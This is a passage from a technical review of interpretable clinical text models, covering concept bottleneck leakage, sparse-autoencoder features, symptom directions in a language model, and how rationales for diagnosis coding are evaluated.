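Models that predicted accurately did not always give good reasons. The best model for predicting 30-day readmission had an AUC of 87.6% using discharge summaries. Zhu and colleagues had five clinicians rate its written reasoning, which averaged 2.8 out of 5 for accuracy and safety, the lowest score among the four tasks the clinicians rated.

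### What a fair comparison needs

The table puts the results side by side. "Same source" means that the test data came from the same collection as the training data.

| Study and task | Data | More readable model | Compared with | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, depression | 63,960 Reddit users | Symptom scores, F1 0.64 | BERT without fine-tuning, 0.82 | Same source |
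| Nguyen and colleagues, depression | As above, for training | Symptom scores, F1 0.35 | BERT without fine-tuning, 0.22 | Other dataset, same website |
| Zhang and colleagues, nine disorders | 26,605 Reddit users | 38 symptoms, F1 57.1% | BERT, 51.5% | Same source |
| Song and colleagues, four disorders | 85,377 Reddit posts | Symptom similarities, F1 90.6% | Fine-tuned RoBERTa, 89.7% | Same source |
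| Karthikeyan and colleagues, death in intensive care | 10,166 notes | 50 answers, AUC 0.869 | Fine-tuned Qwen, 0.882 | Same source |
| Islam and colleagues, rare diseases | 69,146 case reports | Word counts, MRR 0.420 | Combined system, 0.391 | Same source |
| Ahmed, 24 diseases | 1,200 short texts | Word counts, 98.75% correct | Fine-tuned 9B model, 95.42% | Same source |
| Rietberg and colleagues, reason for scan | 823 reports | Word counts, F1 0.83 | Fine-tuned BERTje, 0.82 | Same source |
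| Rijcken and colleagues, violence | 4,280 admission periods | Topics, AUC just under 0.8 | No end-to-end model | Same source |

Only the study of intensive care notes compares findings with full text on clinical notes, and full text performed slightly better. In the appendicitis study, careful extraction also lost little accuracy, but that comparison kept the form fixed. The Reddit studies in which symptoms performed better have weaker labels, and the word-count results concern a different sense of readability.

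The choice of baseline strongly affects such results. In the Dutch study, logistic regression on BERTje's fixed vectors had an F1 of 0.67, while fine-tuning the same encoder gave 0.82. That gap of 0.15 is larger than most of the differences in the table. A researcher who wants to measure how much accuracy is lost by deciding through symptoms has to put as much effort into tuning the end-to-end model as the pipeline, and should also include a current generative model and plain word counts as baselines. If the pipeline gets extra labelled data, the end-to-end model should be able to learn from it too.

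Both models also need access to the same text, unlike in the kidney-stone comparison, where only the keyword model could use the whole summary.

Confidence intervals should be calculated for the difference between the models on the same patients. Two models tend to make errors on the same patients, so the difference is usually more certain than either score. Even so, the appendicitis test, with 68 patients, was too small to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy, because a single AUC of about 0.92 has a margin of roughly ±0.07 at that size.

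Only an external test set, preferably notes from a hospital that contributed nothing to training, can show how much of an end-to-end model's lead comes from shortcuts. None of the clinical comparisons in the table has one. Researchers should report both AUC and F1 on the external set, since the Reddit results show that a misplaced cutoff can look like a failure to generalise. They should also adjust both models' cutoffs on a small local sample, as a hospital would.

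Adding a predictor that receives both the findings and the full text would make the results easier to interpret. If it does no better than a predictor given only the findings, the findings probably contain most of what current methods can use. If it does better at the original hospital but not at a new one, as happened with the free score when models moved from TRT to RSDD, the information missing from the findings was probably a shortcut. If it does better at the new hospital too, that would suggest the form should include more clinical information, such as how long the pain has lasted.

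## Models that decide through, or are read by, named clinical concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a single neural network that first scores named clinical findings and then computes the label from those scores, so a doctor can correct a finding and see how the prediction changes. Some researchers instead train an ordinary classifier and then search its internal vectors for clinical concepts. Both approaches work only if a number labelled "fever" measures fever, which is hard to ensure.

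### Concepts inside the network

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the general form as

y = f(g(x))

The concept encoder g turns the note x into a score for each concept, and the label predictor f turns the scores into a prediction. Developers usually need training notes with labels for both the concepts and the outcome. They can train the two parts in three ways:

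- Independently: g learns to predict concepts from notes, while f learns to predict the outcome from the annotators' true concepts.
- Sequentially: g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces.
- Jointly: g and f learn together by minimising L(label) + λ L(concepts), where λ sets how much errors in the concepts count.

The training of the appendicitis model HIVE resembles independent training, because the model learned from the researchers' own labels. CHiLL's training is closer to sequential training, because its linear model learned from Flan-T5's answers.

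Suppose a small model for the example note uses three concepts, and f is

z = −1.6 + 2.0 × migration + 1.0 × appetite loss + 0.8 × fever

The encoder gives appetite loss a score of 0.90. It gives migration only 0.30, because it fails to connect the two places where the pain was, and it gives fever 0.60 despite the word "denies". The surgeon sees the scores and can replace any of them with 0 or 1.

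| Correction | z | Probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Migration set to 1 | 1.78 | 0.86 |
| Fever set to 0 | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| Both | 1.30 | 0.79 |

If the patient does have appendicitis, the surgeon makes the prediction worse by correcting only the fever, because the two errors had partly cancelled each other out.

Many models pass on a raw value v for each concept instead of a score between 0 and 1, and use the sigmoid function only to display the score. A score of exactly 1 would then need an infinite v, so developers usually take the 95th percentile of v in the data to mean "present" and the 5th percentile to mean "absent", as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*.

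### How a score can carry more than its concept

Leakage is information about the label that passes through a concept score without belonging to the concept. In the notation of the previous section, the score Ĉᵢ leaks if it contains more information about the label than the true concept Cᵢ does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Continuous scores make this easy. Suppose that, for patients whose pain did migrate, joint training produces a migration score of 0.97 when the note contains the residents' word "denies" and 0.93 when it does not. A surgeon would read both as "yes", and the concept loss barely differs (0.03 against 0.07). But if f gives migration a weight of 50, the gap of 0.04 adds 2 to z and multiplies the predicted odds of appendicitis by about 7, so the shortcut still affects the prediction through a score labelled as a symptom.

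A concept's score can also carry information about another concept. If the fever score depends partly on whether the patient vomited, a surgeon who corrects that score also erases some of the model's information about vomiting.

With independent training, f learns only from zeros and ones, so it never learns to use small differences between scores. Sequential training does not train g to encode the label, but f can still use any information about the label that g's scores happen to contain.

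Researchers can only estimate the quantities in the inequality, so they rely on indirect tests. One warning sign is that the scores predict the label better than the true concepts do. For example, CHiLL's numerical answers predicted death in hospital better than the recorded diagnosis codes did, though this isn't conclusive because hospital codes contain errors too. Another warning sign is that predictions get worse when researchers replace the scores with the correct values.

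Almudévar and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards each value v for predicting its concept but does not penalise v for containing other information. On this view, the usual training imposes no real bottleneck, because in the worst case one value could encode the whole note and still satisfy the objective.

Their remedy is to add a penalty that pulls each value towards a fixed target. For yes-or-no concepts, the loss becomes, in simplified form,

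L(label) + β L(concepts) + γ Σⱼ (vⱼ − tⱼ)²

where tⱼ is 3 if concept j is present and −3 if it is absent, and β and γ set the weight of each part. Scores of 0.93 and 0.97 correspond to raw values of about 2.6 and 3.5, and the penalty pulls both towards 3. The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 during training, which makes a difference of 0.9 hard to exploit. A correction has a clear meaning too, because the surgeon's "present" sets v to the same target the model trained on.

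A simpler solution, which Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022, is to round each score to yes or no before f uses it. Most symptom pipelines already do this. Either way, a model that decides only through its concepts cannot use the 18 hours of pain unless duration is on the list of concepts.

### Whether some leakage is acceptable

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Annotation is expensive, and nobody knows in advance everything that will matter. On a dataset of bird photographs, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy as the list of concepts got shorter. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still improves when somebody corrects its concepts. Developers can encourage this by adding a loss for the errors the model makes after all its concepts are set to their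 true values.

The case is less convincing for explanations. One objection to leakage is that a user who sees the concept scores can no longer reconstruct how the model decided. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts. But if a model uses only yes-or-no concepts, those concepts completely determine its prediction, even when they leave much of the patient's illness unexplained. A surgeon can work through that calculation and decide that it omits something important, but can't tell what the calculation included if there is leakage.

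Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, but sets this aside as a general problem with neural networks. Shortcut learning is a central problem in clinical text. The free score that Nguyen and colleagues added to their nine depression symptoms, a deliberate form of leakage, improved predictions on the original dataset but worsened them on another. Leakage that looks harmless in one hospital may therefore be harmful in the next.

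In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) challenge the claim that corrections remain safe. They study hybrid models, which give f an extra vector of unnamed information alongside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions for benign leakage: the extra vector should hold what the concepts leave out, and each concept's information should stay in its own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can still increase the average error by any chosen amount, even when the first condition holds as closely as one likes and the second holds exactly.

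A constructed example shows that the conditions guarantee nothing, but it does not show how often harm occurs. Their experiments are more informative on that. Harm was associated with incomplete lists of concepts, and training on fully corrected notes did not reliably prevent it when users corrected only some of the concepts. Hospital users will usually correct only some, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and a surgeon who knows about the paracetamol will correct only the fever.

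Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty for any correction that raises the loss:

R(S ∪ {i}) ≤ R(S)

Here R(S) is the average loss after correcting the concepts in set S, and the penalty pushes training towards satisfying this inequality for each further concept i. Combined with the loss for full correction, the penalty substantially reduced the frequency and size of the harm without making the model less accurate. Because the penalty applies to the average loss, the model can still make two errors that cancel out for an individual patient, as in the example above.

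Developers can also expand a model's list of concepts. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a system that uses a Llama model to add concepts from the clinical notes. ClinicalBERT fine-tuned on the notes alone had competitive accuracy but supplied no concepts. The team had no true labels for the added concepts, so it is hard to tell whether each score measures the concept it is named for.

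### A bottleneck for diagnosis codes

Sved and Lu (2026), in *SHIFAMIND*, use a modified bottleneck to assign 50 common diagnosis codes to American discharge summaries. Their dataset covers 113,918 hospital stays, with 79,742 for training and 17,088 for testing. Their list of 160 concepts includes test results, treatments, chronic diseases and symptoms such as fever.

ShifaMind's encoder produces a vector for each token and a vector t for the whole summary. Each concept has a query vector, which collects information from the tokens by attention, and the model averages the 160 results into one vector c of 768 numbers. A small network then computes a gate from t and c, consisting of 768 numbers between 0 and 1:

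r = LayerNorm(gate(t, c) × c)

The model multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and LayerNorm rescales the result. A linear layer predicts the codes from r. The gate can reduce some coordinates of c and keep others, depending on the note.

| Model | Average F1 | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ShifaMind | 0.712 | 0.942 |
| LAAT, a network without concepts | 0.711 | 0.947 |
| ShifaMind without the concept queries | 0.689 | 0.936 |
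| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.164 | 0.699 |

ShifaMind matches the best unconstrained model on F1 and is slightly worse on AUC, but its diagnoses don't depend on the concept scores it displays. A separate layer computes those scores from t for people to inspect. If a clinician changed "fever" from 0.9 to 0, the predicted codes would stay the same.

The vector c doesn't provide a readable explanation either. Averaging the 160 results hides how much each concept contributed. The concept labels train only the separate display layer, so nothing in the training ensures that the query that started as "fever" keeps detecting fever. Sved and Lu acknowledge that they have not validated the queries as detectors of their named concepts.

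The version without concept queries applies the gate directly to t, the vector for the whole summary, and reaches 0.689. It retains about 96% of the improvement over the ordinary bottleneck, so the concept queries account for little of it.

The ordinary bottleneck's F1 of 0.164 is also surprisingly low. The concepts include "diabetes", "copd" and "gout", and the same diseases are among the codes, so accurate concept scores should predict those codes well. In the intensive care study by Karthikeyan and colleagues, basing predictions on 50 answers lowered AUC only slightly. Poor training of the ordinary bottleneck probably explains much of ShifaMind's lead, and the fixed cutoff of 0.5 may exaggerate that lead.

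For ShifaMind, Sved and Lu report that 70.4% of true diagnoses were both correctly predicted and supported by a correct related concept, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary bottleneck. Most of this difference arises because ShifaMind found more of the diagnoses, 76.1% on average against 16.2%. These figures imply that about 93% of ShifaMind's correct predictions had a supporting concept, compared with about 91% for the ordinary bottleneck. "Related" is also a loose term. The five concepts related to high cholesterol are aspirin, hypertension, coronary, bypass surgery and diabetes, chosen because they correlate with the diagnosis code.

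The researchers also masked the words for concepts related to a diagnosis in 917 cases. The model's predicted probability of that diagnosis fell by 0.134 on average, while its probabilities for the patient's other diagnoses fell by 0.020. This shows that the model responds to relevant words. However, the concepts related to high blood pressure include the word "hypertension", and masking that word would affect almost any classifier, including one that doesn't use concepts.

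Sved and Lu generated the concept labels with NegEx, a set of rules that looks for words like "denies" within six tokens of a concept, and no clinician checked them. NegEx could therefore mark absent symptoms as present when a long list follows "negative for", as Bai and colleagues' encoder did. Sved and Lu leave expert labels and a study with clinicians to future work.

### Adding up pieces of evidence

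A model can also decide through short written statements instead of a fixed list of concepts. The group behind CHiLL built such a system to warn of cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) in intensive care. As McInerney, Dickinson and colleagues explain in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, Flan-T5 goes through a patient's earlier notes with questions about these diseases and their risk factors. When it finds something relevant, it writes a short piece of evidence. ClinicalBERT then converts each piece eⱼ into a vector h(eⱼ) without access to the others, and the model averages their effects:

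p = σ(b + (1/E) Σⱼ w·h(eⱼ))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, E is the number of pieces, w is a learned vector for the disease, and b reflects how common the disease is. Each product w·h(eⱼ) measures how strongly that piece supports or counts against the diagnosis.

Models of this kind usually add up the votes, but McInerney and colleagues found that averaging worked better because patients have different amounts of evidence. Averaging makes the votes harder to interpret. Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia and one piece of evidence has a vote of +2. That piece alone raises the risk to 65%. If the record also contains three neutral pieces, the average vote falls to +0.5 and the risk is only 29%, although nothing in the record is evidence against pneumonia. The clinician sees a risk for each piece on its own, so a strong piece can look much more influential than it was. The researchers thought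 the individual risks were somewhat inflated.

On the same input, the additive model predicted about as well as black-box versions of ClinicalBERT and Longformer. Replacing the original sentences with generated evidence lowered performance somewhat, so in this system the loss of accuracy came from the extraction step rather than from adding up votes. However, the model cannot learn that two pieces of evidence matter only in combination. If Flan-T5 wrote "pain began around the navel" and "pain now in the right lower abdomen" separately, the model would give each its own vote but would not count the migration of the pain.

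Four clinicians, who were also co-authors, rated evidence from 24 patients' records. They rated 37.8% of the generated pieces useful or very useful when the model ranked them by the size of their votes, and 24.2% when it ranked them by Flan-T5's confidence. The figure was 25.6% for original sentences ranked by their votes. Each percentage is based on only 53 to 56 pieces. The clinicians also found five pieces that Flan-T5 had wholly or partly invented, three of which they had rated "useful" before checking the notes. The formula accurately shows how the model used each statement, even when the statement is false.

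### Finding concepts in a trained model

If a hospital already has a classifier that works, its developers may prefer to look for concepts inside it. A linear probe, described earlier, estimates from one of the model's internal vectors h whether a concept is present:

P(concept) = σ(u·h + k)

The developer learns u and k from labelled examples without changing the model. The further h lies along the direction of the vector u, the more likely the concept is to be present. A probe can detect only concepts that someone has labelled.

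A sparse autoencoder needs no concept labels. It rewrites h as a longer list of features, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

a = ReLU(W h + c)

ĥ = D a + d

Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, D, c and d are learned in training. The squared error keeps the rebuilt ĥ close to h, while the penalty, with strength λ, keeps most of the features aⱼ at zero. Each column dⱼ of D is the direction that feature j adds to the vector. *Position* (2025), which argues for using these tools to discover unknown concepts, justifies sparsity on the grounds that a single text contains only a few of the many concepts in a whole dataset.

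A sparse autoencoder can address the rotation problem from the section on end-to-end models, where fever moved h by (0.71, 0.71) and no single coordinate represented it. The autoencoder can learn one feature that points in that direction, so representing fever takes one active feature instead of two coordinates. But it isn't guaranteed to learn such a feature, and many features still respond to several unrelated things.

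To name a feature, researchers collect the passages where it is most active and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. The name is a hypothesis about those passages. To test whether the classifier uses the feature, they subtract its contribution from h and run the rest of the model:

h′ = h − aⱼ dⱼ

If removing a "denied fever" feature lowers z for the example note from 1.59 to 1.20, the probability drops from 0.83 to 0.77, so the feature evidently affected the prediction. If z does not change, the model may not use the feature, or it may get the same information from elsewhere in h.

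Such features can be fairly stable across hospitals. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, extracted 4,285 features from models of radiology reports, CT scans and blood tests, using data from 14,652 patients. Of these features, 397 predicted at least one of 141 later diseases, for a total of 4,463 predictive links. At a second site, 74.3% of the links held, and 54.7% of the links from reports and scans held at an out-of-state hospital. A feature that the team interpreted as liver cirrhosis and varices was associated with later liver cancer in all four patient groups. These results make it unlikely that the features are accidents of one dataset, but they concern disease prediction and don't show which features a particular classifier relies on.

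### Removing template features during fine-tuning

Mu and Chen use a sparse autoencoder to change what a classifier can learn. Their method, CAST, was the source of the earlier finding that removing formatting features helps to predict deaths after intensive care. They trained autoencoders on 200,000 notes to expand each token's 768 numbers into 8,192 features, of which 64 can be active at a time. (This limit does most of the work of the sparsity penalty.)

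Mu and Chen gave a small Gemini model the ten strongest examples for each feature. The model described the feature, judged whether it was related to mortality and, where relevant, chose a diagnosis code from a list of candidates. They ran this three times and removed a feature only if all three runs classified it as unrelated to mortality and as either formatting or a placeholder left by anonymisation. The removed features included line breaks, tick boxes and placeholders for doctors' names.

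The researchers then froze the lower layers of the encoder, subtracted the unwanted features, and fine-tuned the layers above. The table shows three of the settings, all with the same kind of autoencoder. "Tuned" means they chose the cutoff using separate validation notes.

| Encoder and layer | Method | F1, cutoff 0.5 | F1, tuned | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.260 | 0.294 | 0.832 |
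| | Artefacts deleted from the text | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.855 |
| | CAST | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.858 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.176 | 0.329 | 0.867 |
| | Artefacts deleted from the text | 0.225 | 0.324 | 0.857 |
| | CAST | 0.279 | 0.341 | 0.874 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.203 | 0.279 | 0.856 |
| | Artefacts deleted from the text | 0.304 | 0.284 | 0.837 |
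| | CAST | 0.304 | 0.309 | 0.852 |

CAST's large gains at a cutoff of 0.5 mostly disappear when each model gets a suitable cutoff. CAST had a significantly better AUC in four of the eight comparisons in the main results, but its tuned F1 was not significantly better in any of them. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, deleting the artefacts from the text did almost as well as CAST. The method doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, which is valuable in itself, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is modest.

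Mu and Chen also tested the models on older notes without further training. With the same kind of autoencoder, the change in AUC ranged from −0.008 to +0.024. The older notes came from the same hospital, and the autoencoders had already trained on notes from that collection, so this is a weak test of whether removing template features helps elsewhere.

For each prediction, CAST can list the features that contributed most. It uses a gradient to estimate the effect of removing each feature, instead of rerunning the model without it. On 30 notes, the estimated ranking of features closely matched the ranking from actually removing them, with an average rank correlation of 0.976. The estimates of each effect's size were less precise.

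The feature names are the weak point. One of the features that most increased predicted mortality appears in the main results as "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease. The appendix describes the same feature as the worsening of existing symptoms. Its example, "temp > 101.5, worsening pain" followed by "drainage", looks like standard advice on when to return to hospital. A clinician who saw the short name would look for lung disease in a patient who may not have it.

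In the longer list in the appendix, the feature that raised predicted mortality most was a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding. Either the feature is misnamed or the model still uses something that makes little clinical sense. The naming model also classified 71 to 80% of all features as related to mortality, so the label excludes few of them. No clinician checked the names, and Mu and Chen recommend that experts do so.

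Another limit of the subtraction is that it does not change the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The researchers chose this design to preserve clinical information, but it also preserves any shortcuts in that part.

### Symptom directions in a general language model

In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of symptoms in Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose model from Google. They used 51 short symptom descriptions from diagnostic manuals and questionnaires, sorted by psychiatrists into mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality. They averaged the model's internal vectors for each group to get one direction per group. They used layer 21, where the groups were furthest apart by several measures.

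The three directions were almost parallel, because all the descriptions concern depression. A simple projection would therefore give nearly the same score for each. The team instead found the mixture of the three directions that best matched a passage's average vector c:

β = (V Vᵀ)⁺ V c

The rows of V are the three directions, ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse (which works even when an ordinary inverse is unstable), and β contains the passage's three scores. The researchers tested the method on 423 other passages, from a memoir of depression, a handbook and Reddit. These are the median scores:

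| Type of passage | Mood score | Bodily score | Suicidality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Bodily symptoms | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

Within each column, the matching passages score highest, which Zhu and colleagues take as agreement with clinicians. But within rows, the typical mood passage scores far higher on suicidality than on mood, and passages about bodily symptoms also score highest on suicidality. A clinician who read these scores as one patient's profile would see suicidal thoughts in nearly every case. The scores rank groups of passages but would need recalibration before anyone could use them for an individual.

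The source of the passages may also have influenced the ranking. All 141 mood passages came from the two books, while 75% of the suicidality passages and 62% of those about bodily symptoms came from Reddit. The team had another language model rewrite every passage in the third person to reduce differences in style, but the books and Reddit posts could still differ in subject matter.

The researchers built another direction from the difference between the symptom descriptions and nine cheerful excerpts, to separate depressive text from other text. It distinguished the 423 passages from 423 descriptions of happy moments with an AUC of 0.789. The happy moment with the highest depression score was "Their sore throat cleared up", so the direction may partly detect illness. Zhu and colleagues say it is not reliable enough to classify single passages.

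Like a probe's results, these describe only what Gemma encodes, because Gemma made no diagnosis in this study and nobody removed a direction to see what would change. They would explain a classifier's decisions only if the classifier were built on Gemma and depended on these directions.

### Accuracy, labels and guarantees

| | Strict bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | Bottleneck with leakage or extra information | Concepts found after training |
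|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Loses whatever the list omits | Can match an end-to-end model | Unchanged if researchers only inspect the model |
| Labels needed | Concepts for the training notes | Concepts for the training notes | Examples for probes; names for autoencoder features |
| What a user can rely on | The listed concepts determine the prediction | The displayed concepts may explain only part of it | Removal tests show the effect of particular features |

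Finding concepts after training preserves accuracy because the classifier still uses its whole internal vector. Mu and Chen also report results for a classifier that uses only the autoencoder's features. Its AUC was 0.006 to 0.200 lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the encoder, the layer and the kind of autoencoder. Some of that loss comes from leaving the encoder frozen, but the result suggests that forcing a model to decide through discovered features also lowers accuracy.

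A strict bottleneck's guarantee covers only the second half of the model, from concepts to prediction. The surgeon can be sure that "migration: yes" led to the prediction, but the encoder may have inferred migration from the phrase "typical story for appendicitis", just as the extractor in a symptom pipeline might. Removal tests, by contrast, can reveal that a line break or a name placeholder affected the prediction. A bottleneck would not show this, because no clinician would put line breaks on a list of concepts.

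A bottleneck therefore suits a doctor who wants to correct a prediction, and an autoencoder suits a developer who is looking for shortcuts. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers also use an autoencoder to find concepts missing from a bottleneck's list. Its example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but going deeper into the Earth shortens both, a contradiction that points to depth as the missing concept.

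Parisini and colleagues search for such contradictions between a bottleneck's concepts and an autoencoder's unnamed features, giving more weight to directions that affect the prediction. In 50 simulations, their measure was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, while a measure that ignored the prediction did not distinguish the two. With an appendicitis model, the search would ideally find a feature for how long the pain has lasted. Someone would still have to work out what the feature means, add it to the form, and check that the new score measures duration.

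## Marked passages and written reasons as explanations

A rationale explains a prediction in words instead of scores. It can be a passage selected from the record or a reason that a model writes. For the example note, the passage might be "began around the navel, now in the right lower abdomen". The written reason might be "Appendicitis is likely because the pain has moved to the right lower abdomen and the patient has no appetite."

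A marked passage cannot contain invented facts, and it can hold a finding that no single word expresses, but the surgeon has to work out why it matters. A written reason can explain why and point out what is missing, such as an abdominal examination. However, the model may add details that are not in the note. Either kind of explanation can look convincing even when the prediction depended on something else.

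### Keeping the passage, then deleting it

Two measures test whether a prediction depends on a selected passage:

Sufficiency = p(whole note) − p(passage alone)

Comprehensiveness = p(whole note) − p(note without the passage)

A faithful rationale should score low on the first and high on the second. The table below uses the invented probabilities from the SHAP example, plus two new ones for the passages alone. The probability for the whole note is 0.83.

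| Marked passage | Passage alone | Sufficiency | Note without it | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "began around the navel, now in the right lower abdomen" | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| "denies fever" | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.11 |

The migrating pain is the better rationale on both measures. Marking the entire note would score better still, because sufficiency would be zero and deletion would leave nothing, so the scores mean little unless the length of the passage is fixed. Repetition can also hide the model's reliance on a finding. If the note ended with "classic migratory pain", deleting the first mention might hardly change the probability. A classifier trained on whole notes may also give odd predictions for a ten-word fragment.

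The definitions vary between studies. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, measure how much performance drops over a whole test set instead of the change in one probability. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, subtract the loss from 1, so the migrating pain would have a sufficiency of 0.85 and higher would be better.

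### Experts' evidence for diagnosis codes

Medical coding is a useful test case because professional coders have marked the words that justify each code. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues released MDACE, a dataset of records from 302 American hospital admissions. It contains 9,499 marked pieces of evidence, which average about two tokens each. One team of coders marked only as much evidence as each code needed. A second team marked all the evidence it could find in a subset of the records.

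*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) compared the two teams on 118 notes that both had annotated. The teams shared 331 codes, but the first team's evidence was a strict subset of the second team's for only 55 of them. That count may leave out codes for which both teams marked exactly the same words. Even so, the experts' evidence looks more like one acceptable answer than the only correct one. Some of it is also incomplete, such as when one coder justified a history of smoking with just "in the distant past".

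Beckh and colleagues examined two coding models on 61 discharge summaries containing 586 pieces of evidence. To find each model's evidence, they multiplied its attention weights by gradient-based scores and kept the words above a threshold. One model had been trained on the coders' evidence, and in roughly 80% of cases its selected words included at least one token that a coder had marked.

That criterion is lenient, and exact matches were much rarer. However, two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, judged that about half of the complete misses were the right term elsewhere in the document.

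A more serious limit is that the model assigned the code in only 374 of the 586 cases. No coder had marked evidence for the codes that the model assigned wrongly, so the analysis leaves them out and the 80% doesn't cover them. Coders who use the software see explanations for wrong proposals as well as right ones, and need them most when a proposal is wrong.

Some of the selected words raise the same problem as shortcuts. The models selected "acyclovir" along with "shingles", and "ACE", from the name of a class of blood pressure drugs, along with "hypertension". If a doctor prescribed the drug because of the diagnosis, the drug's name adds no independent support for that diagnosis.

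Li and colleagues argue that MDACE makes trained models look worse than they are. Its coders assigned codes from scratch, and on average only 37% of the codes overlap with those in the original hospital data, from which the models learn. PLM-ICD, a widely used coding model, had 78% of its eight top-ranked codes right on the original labels but 55% on MDACE. Li and colleagues therefore built a new dataset of 150 discharge summaries with 5,391 marked passages, averaging 5.4 tokens each. They compared several sources of rationales with it, using F1 for the overlap:

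| Source of the passages | Exact passages | Exact tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash, given the code | 21.6% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.3, given the code | 18.6% | 27.8% |
| Medical terms already linked to codes | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| The 200 tokens with most attention in PLM-ICD | 0.5% | 4.3% |

The last row is unfair to PLM-ICD. The experts marked about 13 tokens per code, so even a selection of 200 tokens that contained all of them would have an F1 of about 12%. But the match was also poor with 50 tokens, where the highest possible F1 would be about 42%. PLM-ICD reached 9.5% on the 50 most common codes.

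The attention-based passages did better on faithfulness. With only its 200 most-attended tokens, 11 to 16% of the text, PLM-ICD lost 10% of its precision on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. Deleting the most-attended tokens hurt PLM-ICD less than it hurt another model, LAAT, probably because PLM-ICD could get the same information from elsewhere in the summary. PLM-ICD's rationales were therefore fairly sufficient but not very comprehensive, and experts would not have chosen them.

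Gemini received the code that PLM-ICD had assigned and searched the summary for passages to support it, so those passages cannot show why PLM-ICD assigned the code. They may still help a coder check whether the code is justified.

### Training a coding model to mark better evidence

Li and colleagues used Gemini's passages to train two kinds of coding model. The first adds a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever the model's attention differs from Gemini's markings. The second treats coding as entity recognition, the task of finding and labelling phrases. It marks a phrase such as "T2DM" and labels it with the code for type 2 diabetes, so the passage and the code come from the same step. The researchers trained the two on different data, so each has its own baseline:

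| Model | Coding F1, macro | Coding F1, micro | Token match with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 68.2% | 73.4% | 9.5% |
| With the attention penalty | 67.9% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| PLM-ICD, second dataset | 61.1% | 68.2% | 8.1% |
| Entity recognition | 53.5% | 67.8% | 21.8% |

The penalty had little effect. Entity recognition produced far more plausible passages but lowered macro F1, which counts every code equally, by 7.6 points. Micro F1, which pools all the predictions, barely changed, so the loss is mostly in the less common codes. The researchers call this a clear trade-off. The trade-off may be smaller with more data, since they trained the entity recogniser on only 5,000 summaries.

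Plausibility scores also depend on the annotators' habits. When Gemini's instructions included examples from five annotated summaries, its token match for high blood pressure rose from 27% to 54%. Presumably Gemini could already recognise high blood pressure, and the examples mainly taught it how much text these experts tend to mark.

### Highlights or more reports

Showing a classifier the words that experts say justify a label might make it more accurate and easier to explain. Metzner and colleagues tested this with 128,649 pathology reports, each labelled with one of 69 primary cancer sites, and 99,125 passages that specialists had highlighted to justify the site. The passages averaged 14 words, about 4% of a report.

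Researchers trained the encoder Clinical-Longformer on 87,252 reports. They then added either 96,679 of the marked passages, each as a separate short training text, or the same number of new labelled reports. They repeated this with a version of the encoder that has an extra attention mechanism for phrases.

| Model | Measure | Reports only | Plus rationales | Plus more reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
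| Standard | Accuracy | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.903 |
| | Macro F1 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.611 |
| With phrase attention | Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.908 |
| | Macro F1 | 0.597 | 0.617 | 0.625 |

Adding reports helped more than adding highlighted passages in every row. This is expected because a report contains over 40 times as many words as a highlighted passage. The comparison also counts training examples, not working hours. A specialist who has just read a report to label it can highlight the reason quickly, but has to read a new report from the beginning. Metzner and colleagues accept that marking the label and the rationale together gives the best return, but recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal.

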